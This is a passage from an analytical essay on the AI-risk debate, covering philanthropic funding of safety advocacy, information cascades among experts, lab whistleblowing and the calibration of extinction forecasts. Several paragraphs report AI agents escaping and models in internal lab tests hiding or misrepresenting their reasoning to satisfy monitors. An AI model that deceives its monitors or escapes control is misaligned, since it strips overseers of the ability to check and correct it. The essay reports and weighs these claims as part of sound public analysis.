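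Other companies' money was going towards opposing regulation altogether. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman signed Trump's voluntary safety agreement after he and his wife had given 25 million dollars to Leading the Future. OpenAI says the gift was personal. The case fits Sacks's worry less well than that of Wei and colleagues' interviewees, who worried that companies would win weak rules.

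### Do philanthropic funders steer the debate?

Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Tuna do much of their giving through Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. They have been open about wanting to influence AI policy, and Forbes India reports that their grants fund research, advocacy and lobbying. According to Freedom Bunker's *Follow The Money* (2026), the foundation launched a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University with 55 million dollars in 2019 and later added 38.9 million. In 2023 Politico reported that the foundation was paying the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Politico also found that the think tank RAND had received more than 15 million dollars from the foundation that year and had helped to draft parts of Biden's executive order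 on AI.

The foundation is also the main funder of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, places reporters in newsrooms and pays for articles. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* lists Bloomberg, TIME, The Guardian and NBC News among the outlets that have taken Tarbell's fellows. The figure in the title refers to the average grant per article. Freedom Bunker reports that Tarbell gave the broadcaster NPR $730,000 in October 2026 for a reporting team and a podcast on AI.

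The Dossier suggests a financial motive, because Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021 and strict regulation might protect the company. But greed is a poor explanation of what he and Tuna do. They first gave money to reduce AI risk about a decade ago, before AI laboratories looked profitable. In early 2025 they moved the Anthropic stake, worth an estimated $500 million that November, into a non-profit vehicle so that any large return would go to charity. They would still have more to spend on their causes if Anthropic's value rose.

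A group can also capture a debate out of conviction, which is closer to what The Stanford Review alleges. It says that effective altruists used the escape of OpenAI's agents, an open letter from AI company employees and Jacob Coxon's resignation to win support for a slowdown. Its evidence is mostly personal and financial ties. One organiser of the letter had an account on an effective altruist forum and spoke at a conference in 2016. Another gave to the same political fund as Anthropic. In a small field, people will have ties like these whether or not they coordinate. The events were also real, and about 1,300 employees of the leading laboratories signed the letter.

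Members of the supposed network also quarrelled in public over Anthropic's bill. The Stanford Review puts Encode at the centre of the campaign and treats Anthropic's money as part of the network, yet Encode's general counsel was among the bill's angriest critics. Hashim, who edits Transformer, called the bill weak, even though the founders of Transformer's main funder had invested in Anthropic. These people share a fear of catastrophe, but they were not taking orders from Anthropic.

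A change of funder would make a larger difference here than in Anthropic's case. Most of the researchers would probably still worry about AI, but far fewer of them would have salaries, and fewer reporters would have time to call them. A fellow whom Tarbell places at a newspaper may write exactly what she would have written anyway, but the newspaper might not otherwise have had an AI reporter, and Tarbell chose her. Showing that the grants slant coverage would require comparing the funded articles with others from the same newsrooms, which neither The Dossier nor Freedom Bunker does. If the funders wanted the press to dwell on extinction, they had had little success by October 2024, since Allaham and colleagues found that few articles on AI's harms up to then had mentioned it.

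Transformer has also criticised its own side over disclosure. Its article *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* objects that Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the Public First election funds, had given those funds at least 5.5 million dollars from anonymous donors. Articles that Tarbell pays for carry a notice, so readers can at least see the connection. But an outlet may criticise its allies' tactics without questioning their beliefs. A grant to a reporter who thinks the danger of catastrophe is negligible would be a better sign of independence.

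The executive order is the clearest case of influence on policy. People whose employer had taken the foundation's money helped write the order, which required developers to report their largest training runs and safety test results to the government. Whether this harmed the public depends on whether the reports were worth the burden on companies, which Sacks complained about. The order's supporters saw the reports as an easy way to get the evidence that everyone said was missing. The order lasted only fifteen months, so the funders did not have lasting control over policy.

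Other donors use the same methods. Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) notes that Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan fund AI research on disease, and that Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and his wife Lori donate computing capacity to universities. Such gifts may do much good, but they also give scientists a reason to think well of AI. Birhane's laboratory, which studies corporate capture, has grants from the MacArthur Foundation and from a group backed by Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay. AI safety research differs in how much of it depends on one foundation. A safety researcher who comes to doubt the danger may have few other funders to apply to, whereas a university scientist who falls out with Nvidia has many.

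## Conformity and silence among experts

Experts can settle on one view without pressure from a company or donor. In Kwak's account of cultural capture, friendship and status drew regulators towards the banks. But people with no such ties who want only to be right can also agree on a mistake, because each sensibly takes account of what the others think. Some experts may see the mistake and say nothing, because they would lose money or a career by speaking up. Either way, the public hears more agreement than the experts' own evidence supports.

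### How sensible people agree on a wrong answer

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes information cascades, in which people each follow earlier opinions and set aside their own evidence, so their agreement stops adding information. One of the paper's examples is a manuscript that two journals have rejected. A referee at a third journal who knows this may reject it too, even if he rather likes it, and a fourth journal then learns nothing new about the manuscript from his rejection.

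Suppose a group has to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a new AI model is safe to release, and both answers are equally likely at the start. Each person has private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time. They speak in turn, and everyone hears the earlier answers but not the evidence behind them. Anyone who finds the overall evidence evenly balanced goes with their own private evidence.

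The first speaker gives the answer her own evidence supports. So does the second, because if his evidence contradicts her answer, the two cancel out and he follows his own. If both say no, the third speaker says no even if her own evidence supports yes, because it is outweighed two to one. The fourth speaker learns nothing from her answer, since she would have said no either way. He is in the same position she was, so he also says no, as does everyone after him.

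The first two speakers are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In the remaining 42% of cases they disagree, and the third speaker is in the same position as the first. This repeats until a pair agrees. The chance that they agree on the wrong answer is therefore 0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 15.5%. The chance that the group is still undecided after ten speakers is 1.3%.

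If fifteen people voted in private, the majority would be wrong only about 5% of the time. Adding more speakers to a cascade doesn't help, and a thousand people who speak in turn are about as reliable as five who vote in private.

| How the group decides, if each person's evidence is right 70% of the time | Chance of a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| One person decides alone | 30% |
| In turn, after a first speaker whose evidence is right 71% of the time | 29% |
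| In turn, and undecided people toss a coin | 24.7% |
| Five people vote privately | 16.3% |
| In turn, and undecided people follow their own evidence | 15.5% |
| Fifteen people vote privately | 5.0% |

In the 1992 paper's model, undecided people toss a coin. This makes mistakes more common, because listeners can no longer tell whether the second speaker agreed with the first on the evidence or by chance. The 29% in the table illustrates an effect that *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) attributes to "fashion leaders". If everyone knows that the first speaker is even slightly better informed, the second defers to her at once, and the whole group relies on one person's evidence. According to the Talmud, the judges of the ancient Hebrew high court avoided this by voting in reverse order of seniority.

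A cascade is also fragile, because everyone in it can work out how little evidence it rests on. In the example, one new piece of public evidence for yes would make the next speaker rely on her own evidence again. The 1992 paper contrasts this with conformity caused by punishment of dissenters or a wish to fit in, which small shocks do not break. A consensus that collapses after a minor event was probably a cascade. One that survives strong contrary evidence is more likely to depend on punishment, unless its members have good reasons that outsiders don't know about.

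Cascades depend on people saying which answer they favour without saying how likely they think it is. If each speaker gave an honest probability, the first might say 70% for her favoured answer. The second would then say 84% if his evidence agreed with hers and 50% if it did not, so listeners could work out what he had seen. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that people seldom give probabilities. When asked about films or political candidates, they usually just say which they prefer. The review also cites studies of cascades among transplant patients, who turned down good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue had, and in the medical literature, where unfounded claims spread from one paper's citations to the next.

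### Whether AI experts judge for themselves

People can only sign an open letter or not, and later signatories can see the earlier names. The letters of 2023 could therefore have produced a cascade, in which people follow earlier signatories instead of their own judgement. Hinton and Bengio were the better-informed people whom others might have followed. This doesn't prove that a cascade occurred, and many signatories had explained their reasons at length, so others could check them. Sceptics are also following the crowd if they dismiss the danger only because respected colleagues do.

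If sceptics were in a cascade, many of them would probably not know the arguments they reject. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as keeping themselves running, and 63% of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. The same was true of 58% for scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Among those who knew little about scalable oversight, 41% agreed that people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 15% of those who knew it well.

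Some of Field's results count against the idea that unfamiliarity explains most of the scepticism. Only 21% of the experts knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, but 51% expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself. Many had evidently met the idea under another name or thought of it themselves. Field also gave participants a short passage to read. Warnings about advanced AI had much the same effect as a magazine article that never mentioned the subject, and neither changed opinions much. One short passage is a weak test, but the warnings should have changed opinions more if ignorance were the main cause of scepticism.

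The safety researchers in the survey had gaps too. They knew somewhat less than their colleagues about standard machine-learning methods, though there were only about ten of them, mostly from the fellowship programme that funded the study. Few of the experts dismissed the subject altogether, since 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Mistakes can also survive because the people who might correct them work in a different field. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often researchers in AI safety and AI ethics write papers together. They found 6,442 papers on either subject in the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. They used keywords to class each paper as safety, ethics or mixed, classed the authors by their papers, and mapped co-authorship among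 the 4,564 people who had written at least two. Of the co-authorship links, 83.1% joined authors of the same class. A chain of five or fewer shared papers connected 16.9% of the possible pairs of a safety and an ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random.

Roytburg and Miller call the divide between AI safety and AI ethics researchers a schism, which is too strong. In their co-authorship network, 51% of authors counted as mixed because their papers used keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller also stress that 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two groups, so contact depends on a few people. But when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, the figure was still 86.4%, so nearly all of that concentration reflects how researchers in general collaborate rather than the divide between the fields. Specialists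 in most subjects write mainly with one another, and co-authorship does not show whose work they read.

Separation between safety and ethics researchers can be useful. If the two groups rarely talk but reach the same conclusion about a model, their agreement is better evidence for it than agreement within either group.

Research on LessWrong, the forum where much of the argument about extinction began, found less division. The study covered 884 posts on AI risk from the year before ChatGPT's release and the year after. It distinguished abstract dangers, such as a superintelligence with its own goals, from tangible ones, such as criminals using a chatbot to write malicious software. Under a loose standard for classifying posts, 94% of authors had written about both. The share of posts about tangible dangers rose from 28.5% to 39.5% after the release, so members were at least responding to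 events as well as to one another.

The 94% overlap found under the loose standard fell to 2.3% when the researchers counted only the posts that their software could classify most confidently. The looser figure is probably closer to the truth, because most posts mixed the two subjects, but it covers a narrow range of concerns. Tangible danger in this study mainly meant the misuse of AI by criminals and terrorists, which safety researchers also study. An author could therefore cover both categories without ever writing about discrimination or doubting that catastrophe is likely. The LessWrong findings are compatible with a real gap between safety and ethics.

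Effective altruists have argued about conformity among themselves more openly than most movements do. In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who study existential risk, published a paper criticising their field and said that some senior colleagues had tried to stop them, partly for fear of losing funding. In 2023 a group of members wrote under a shared pseudonym that the movement deferred too much to a few leading figures and that people censored themselves to protect their careers. These critics describe a consensus maintained by fear of punishment, which would be harder to break than one produced by a cascade. However, in 2022 the movement ran a contest with $100,000 in prizes for criticism of its ideas. Insiders judged the entries, so the contest may have favoured criticism that they already found reasonable.

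Other members think people in the movement defer too little. They believe that someone who runs a mediocre project on a personal hunch would often do more good by following the consensus. Whether someone finds deference excessive depends partly on whether they think the consensus is right.

### What staff can say about their employers

A few well-informed people can stop a group from settling on the wrong answer, but Wolitzky (2022) says in the MIT lecture *Observational Learning and Herd Behavior* that their evidence must be very strong and everyone must recognise them as experts. Otherwise, listeners will take their dissent for a mistake. The people with the strongest evidence about the newest AI models mostly work for the companies that build them, so a company that silences its staff prevents the people best placed to correct everyone else from doing so.

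In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, refused, although he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares, but Piper then published company documents that contained that threat and bore his signature. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and within days it began releasing former staff from the promise. That July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had also barred criticism of the company, and said it had stopped using such terms.

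The secrecy clause probably misled outsiders more than the ban on criticism did. People can ignore a former employee's silence if they know she is barred from speaking, but otherwise they may take it as a sign that she saw nothing wrong.

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter that claimed a "right to warn" about advanced AI. Six were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, to support a culture of open criticism, and not to punish staff who go public after other channels have failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because these mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers they feared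 did not involve lawbreaking. The request about going public is the most contentious, because a leak might reveal secrets that help a rival or a hacker, and an employee may misjudge a danger. The signatories accepted that companies could still protect trade secrets.

Legislators have since met some of these demands. The Californian law that Anthropic supported in 2025 protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities or to a manager, whether or not the company has broken a law. The largest developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally. But the protections cover only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed a danger could not rely on them. They also don't cover anyone who goes to a newspaper. The European Union's AI Act extends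 existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act, but not to those who report dangers that no rule forbids. In the US Senate, the Republican Chuck Grassley introduced a federal whistleblower bill in May 2025 with support from both parties.

By 2026 many employees were speaking out anyway. In February, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) described experts at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies who had resigned in protest or gone public with their fears. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cited a source who said the attack on Hugging Face that summer had changed how the laboratories thought about building larger models safely. After the same attack, Jacob Coxon resigned and about 1,300 laboratory employees signed an open letter.

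On 24 November, Axios published the most serious report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Mills wrote that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest models could be released safely. Her more than two dozen sources said the models had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some employees thought researchers could solve the problem, some wanted to keep the strongest models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Several feared that executives would put profit first.

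Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but the companies employ thousands of people, and some of the sources worked elsewhere. Mills names none of the sources and does not estimate how many employees share their doubts, so "many" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of it. Worried people also have more reason than others to talk to a reporter. Still, neither company's reply reads like a denial. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

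If the sources are right, the public had been hearing a calmer version of what staff believed. In September, Fortune (2026) quoted a researcher who said that more senior employees were more worried, which fits Coxon's complaint about their calm public statements. The gap between public statements and private beliefs had narrowed by November, after both chief executives called for a slowdown. Even without a legal agreement, loyalty and fear for the company's prospects could explain the remaining gap.

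Silence can end suddenly, as a cascade can. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe an analysis of the Leipzig protests that helped bring down East Germany's communist government. According to that analysis, when a crowd was larger than expected, people saw how widespread the opposition was, and more of them joined the next protest. An open letter with 1,300 names may have had a similar effect on AI company staff who had thought they were alone.

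But this also means the names are not 1,300 independent judgements. Some employees may have known of the danger for a long time and only now felt safe to say so. Others may have had no strong evidence and followed colleagues they respected, in which case the alarm could be partly a cascade. Counting signatures cannot distinguish these cases, but asking each person what they had seen could. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, Representative Greg Casar responded to the Axios report by saying that Americans deserved to hear from these employees directly. A hearing would be most useful if it asked them what they had observed themselves before asking what they concluded.

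### Stating an impression before deferring

Effective altruists have a norm of distinguishing independent impressions from all-things-considered beliefs. In *Independent impressions*, Aird (2021) defines an independent impression as what a person would believe if they gave no weight to the fact that others disagree. It can draw on other people's reasons, but not on their mere agreement or reputation. What the person believes after also weighing other people's opinions is often called their all-things-considered belief. Under the norm, people say which of the two they are reporting, share their independent impressions in discussion, and act on their all-things-considered beliefs.

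In the cascade example, the third speaker has heard two people say no, but her own evidence points to yes. Taking everything into account, she should think no is 70% likely. Under the norm, she reports both her own evidence and this overall estimate, so the fourth speaker can add her evidence to the rest. If everyone does this, the fifteenth person can draw on fifteen pieces of evidence and will be wrong about 5% of the time instead of 15.5%.

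Wolitzky shows that the rest of a group can eventually learn the truth even if only every hundredth speaker answers without hearing the others, provided everybody knows which speakers these are. He calls these speakers sacrificial lambs, because they give up the benefit of other people's knowledge. The norm of independent impressions avoids this sacrifice, since people can report their own view and still act on the combined one.

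The norm works less well in practice than in the example. People who have heard a respected colleague's opinion can't easily work out what they would have thought without it. Their impressions may also come from the same few books and blogs, so fifteen people's impressions may not be fifteen separate pieces of evidence. The norm also won't help an employee who fears losing her job for stating her impression.

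Deference is often reasonable. *Independent impressions* argues that it would be very inefficient for everyone to form an informed view on every question that affects their choice of career or research, especially as a movement grows and its members specialise. *Deference Culture in EA* gives the example of a newcomer with an established career who has read one book on effective altruism. He wants to save lives and reduce pain but doesn't want to study how, so he gives 10% to charities that specialists recommend. The same essay advises less deference on how to weigh extra income against lives saved, because the people he would defer to are much less confident about that.

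Deference to AI specialists makes most sense on questions they can check, such as whether a model broke out of a test or hid its reasoning. It is much harder to justify on the probability of extinction, because nobody has a record of successful predictions about it and the answer depends on which experts one chooses.

People choosing what to research have a further reason to trust their own impressions. If they all acted on the same consensus, nobody would study the possibilities that most experts consider unlikely, and nobody would be ready if one turned out to be true.

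## Calibration: stating how likely a harm is and how sure one can be

Listeners can weigh an expert's opinion only if they know how likely the expert thinks the harm is and how good the grounds for that estimate are. Experts disagree widely about the risk of extinction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he thought AI had a better than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. The economist Tim Harford replied in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) by asking what a sensible estimate would look like. People can answer that question for most forecasts by waiting to see what happens.

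### Calibration, confidence and informativeness

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being useful. Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100. Someone who says "30%" every morning is calibrated, since it rains on 30% of the days, but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster says "90%" on 20 of the days, and it rains on 18 of them. She says "15%" on the other 80, and it rains on 12. She is just as well calibrated, but her forecasts are far more informative because they distinguish days when rain is likely from days when it is unlikely.

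How likely someone thinks an event is differs from how confident they are in that estimate. A man who has tossed a coin a thousand times might give heads a 50% chance, and he might also give 50% to one side in a match between two teams he has never heard of. He can be confident in his figure for the coin, but he should expect to change his figure for the match as soon as he learns anything about the teams. A listener who hears only "50%" can't tell how confident he is.

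### Scoring a forecast

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed what is now the most common way of scoring forecasts. For a single event the Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, a 10% forecast scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and a 60% forecast scores 0.16. If it does not happen, they score 0.01 and 0.36. Over the 100 days, the forecaster who always said 30% averages 0.21 and the more informative one averages 0.12.

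The score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but announces p, her expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Her announcement affects only the first term, which is smallest when she announces what she believes.

Scoring forecasts against outcomes cannot usefully test predictions of extinction. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If it has not happened by 2100, a forecaster who said 10% will get a Brier score of 0.01 and one who said 1% will get 0.0001. Both will look excellent, although one put the risk ten times higher, and the scores will arrive decades after governments needed them.

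Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster's record on other questions cannot show whether he exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who is identical except that he never goes below 1%. They calculate that someone would have to score about a trillion forecasts with the Brier score to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would do better. The logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, would still require about a hundred million.

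Those totals are so large partly because the two hypothetical forecasters answer different questions, so luck obscures the difference between them. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under either rule, or about 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%. That is still many questions, but a long-running tournament on rare disasters could begin to detect the exaggeration that Narayanan and Kapoor call "simply empirically undetectable". It would not show that skill at forecasting rare accidents carries over to extinction.

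### The tournament of 2022

The most thorough attempt to forecast extinction is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute's funders include Coefficient Giving. The 169 participants were 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers, and 80 superforecasters, who had excellent records on short-term questions, mostly about world affairs.

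Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then argued online, first in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams. Finally, each team read another team's reasoning. Participants could earn bonuses for persuasive explanations and for predicting other people's forecasts, so that rewards did not have to wait until 2100. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they typically spent dozens of hours on the exercise.

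The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, about an eighth as high. The AI experts also disagreed widely with one another, with a quarter saying 12% or more and a quarter saying 0.25% or less.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of argument neither side had materially moved the other's views. Some participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting his own reasoning in the meantime. Another doubted that written comments could settle such complicated questions. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

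Other results suggest that people's general outlook affected their estimates, as well as evidence about AI. People who gave high odds of an AI disaster also tended to give high odds of pandemics and nuclear war. The choice of experts may have mattered too, because 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A different set of AI experts might have had a different median, though this doesn't make these experts' estimates wrong.

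The wording of the question can matter even more. When the organisers surveyed members of the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. The examples shown with the questions may have caused part of this gap, because the odds group had seen more examples of very rare events. An employee of the institute thought practised forecasters would be less easily swayed, but the tournament did not test this.

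### Checking the short-term forecasts

By 2025 the organisers knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares the forecasts with the results. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what happened.

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
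|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four outcomes, but still not well. If the olympiad forecasts are treated as single predictions, the experts' Brier score is 0.84 and the superforecasters' is 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. The four outcomes are also not independent tests, since anyone who underestimated AI in general would have forecast all four badly.

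The experts made larger mistakes than the superforecasters on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost 3.50 dollars a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 4.50 dollars, but it cost 7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that past trends would continue, although the median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's.

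The correlations between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero, so the organisers could not use accuracy to judge whose view of extinction to trust, as they had hoped to do. The results therefore neither justify dismissing the worried participants as poor forecasters nor prove them right about extinction. But anyone whose low estimate of the risk depended on expecting slow progress in AI now has a reason to raise it.

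Forecasters continued to underestimate AI after the tournament. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who has long worked in effective altruism, compared his own and others' predictions with the previous 18 months of progress. In December 2024 the median AI researcher in a large survey expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI's solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He found that the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic and nearly everyone else was too cautious. But he and most other forecasters had rightly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by then. A forecaster can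 therefore misjudge what AI can do and still correctly predict how quickly it changes society, as Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology would suggest.

### The expert panel, and what the numbers count

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and the general public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Repeating the survey shows how opinion changes and lets the institute score the short-term forecasts.

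In its first report, the institute misinterpreted some of the panel's forecasts. Panellists had predicted what share of the panel would later say that a given scenario had come true, but the institute reported these shares as the probability of the scenario. If every panellist were certain that 30% of the panel would later choose the rapid-progress scenario, the average answer would be 30%, even though they would all be certain that most of the panel would reject it. Readers pointed out the mistake in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute corrected the report.

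The panel's ninth survey, from May and June 2026, covered catastrophes. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves. If progress up to 2030 is slow, the median expert gives a 2% chance that by 2100 AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If progress is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best people at mental and physical tasks, the figure is 10%. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which covers the tenth survey, reports that the same rapid progress could add ten years to life expectancy.

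These figures are easy to confuse with others that measure something else. The table compares the tournament and the panel with a December 2024 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the survey's results in Hungarian.

| Who answered | What they estimated | By when | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% |
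| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI researchers, 2024 | AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | No date | 10% |
| Panel experts, 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity | 2100 | 5% |
| Panel experts, 2026 | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does 100 billion dollars of damage | 2050 | 62% |

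The researchers' 10% is compatible with the tournament's 3%, because a permanent loss of power that leaves people alive counts towards the first figure but not the second. Only about one in ten of the 19,874 people invited to the researchers' survey replied. Their mean answer was 18.3%, well above the median, because a minority gave very high numbers. A newspaper could accurately report either the mean or the median as what AI researchers think.

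The word "catastrophic" causes similar trouble. In June 2026, GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reported that 272 experts rated 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to lead to a catastrophe if nobody did more to prevent it. A loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, though it would be far less severe than the deaths of 800 million people. The categories also overlap, so adding the 18 probabilities would be a mistake.

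Even specialists can mistake which outcome a probability refers to. In September 2025, Dario Amodei put the chance that things would go "really, really badly" with AI at 25%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cited this figure as his estimate of the chance of human extinction.

That announcement introduced a dashboard on which four leading AI models forecast disasters. Their median probability of an AI catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 6%, compared with 2% for human experts, and the models' estimates ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The institute says that the best AI models now approach superforecasters in accuracy, but it can check this only on questions whose outcomes are known. The models may have learned from published human forecasts, in which case their estimates are not independent evidence. The dashboard's forecasts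 of smaller harms may be more useful. As Harford notes, people can observe those harms, and they may provide evidence about the larger ones.

### Are the numbers too unreliable to guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor object that governments may restrict people's freedom based on probabilities that nobody can justify. They do not oppose forecasting itself. A forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events, as a car insurer does, or to a reliable theory. Astronomers use both for asteroids, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can calculate how often larger ones should occur. Extinction by AI has no close precedent, and there is no reliable theory for calculating its probability. Tournament participants' written explanations were mostly speculation about what a superintelligence might do, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that attaching a number to such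 speculation makes it look like measurement.

They also suspect the numbers are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Rewarding participants for predicting one another's answers could make the problem worse. Now that the medians are public, a participant in a future tournament could score well by staying close to them, as in an information cascade.

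One of their arguments is weaker. They say that an unsure forecaster has an incentive to choose the high end of her range, because the logarithmic score imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to something that happens. But as they acknowledge in a footnote, she gets the best expected score by reporting the average of her range. If she thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10%, the average is about 5%, which looks alarming beside 0.01% but follows from her uncertainty.

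Defenders of forecasting reply that refusing to give a number only hides the judgement. A government that allows AI development to continue has judged the danger small enough to accept, whether or not anyone has put a number on it. Narayanan and Kapoor also make a forecast about an unprecedented event when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. When Lina Khan, then the head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%, they replied that this was about a thousand times too high for the label, a point that would have been hard to make without numbers.

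Stating probabilities as numbers can also expose inconsistency. Suppose one person puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and thinks there is an 80% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will cause a huge power cut first. If the power cut happens, her estimate of catastrophe should not rise above 12.5%, because an 80% chance of a power cut followed by a 12.5% chance of catastrophe already accounts for her original 10%. Someone who gave catastrophe 1% and the power cut 2% could reasonably raise his estimate to as much as 50%. If both state their numbers in advance, others can check whether they respond to events as they should.

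This reply shows why people should state their estimates, but it doesn't show that governments should put them straight into a calculation. Multiplying the chance of extinction by the value of everyone who might ever live leads back to Pascal's wager. Even if a policymaker counts only people alive today, using an estimate of 1% instead of 0.01% could change the decision on whether to ban a technology. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help whatever the risk turns out to be. That is sensible, but somebody still has to decide about measures that would be worthwhile if the risk were 5% and wasteful if it were 0.01%.

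People may also have an accurate number and still not know what to prepare for. Harford tells a story about planners at a mainframe company who carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Their forecast might have been perfect, but they had not asked whether customers would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles.

### Separating likelihood from evidence

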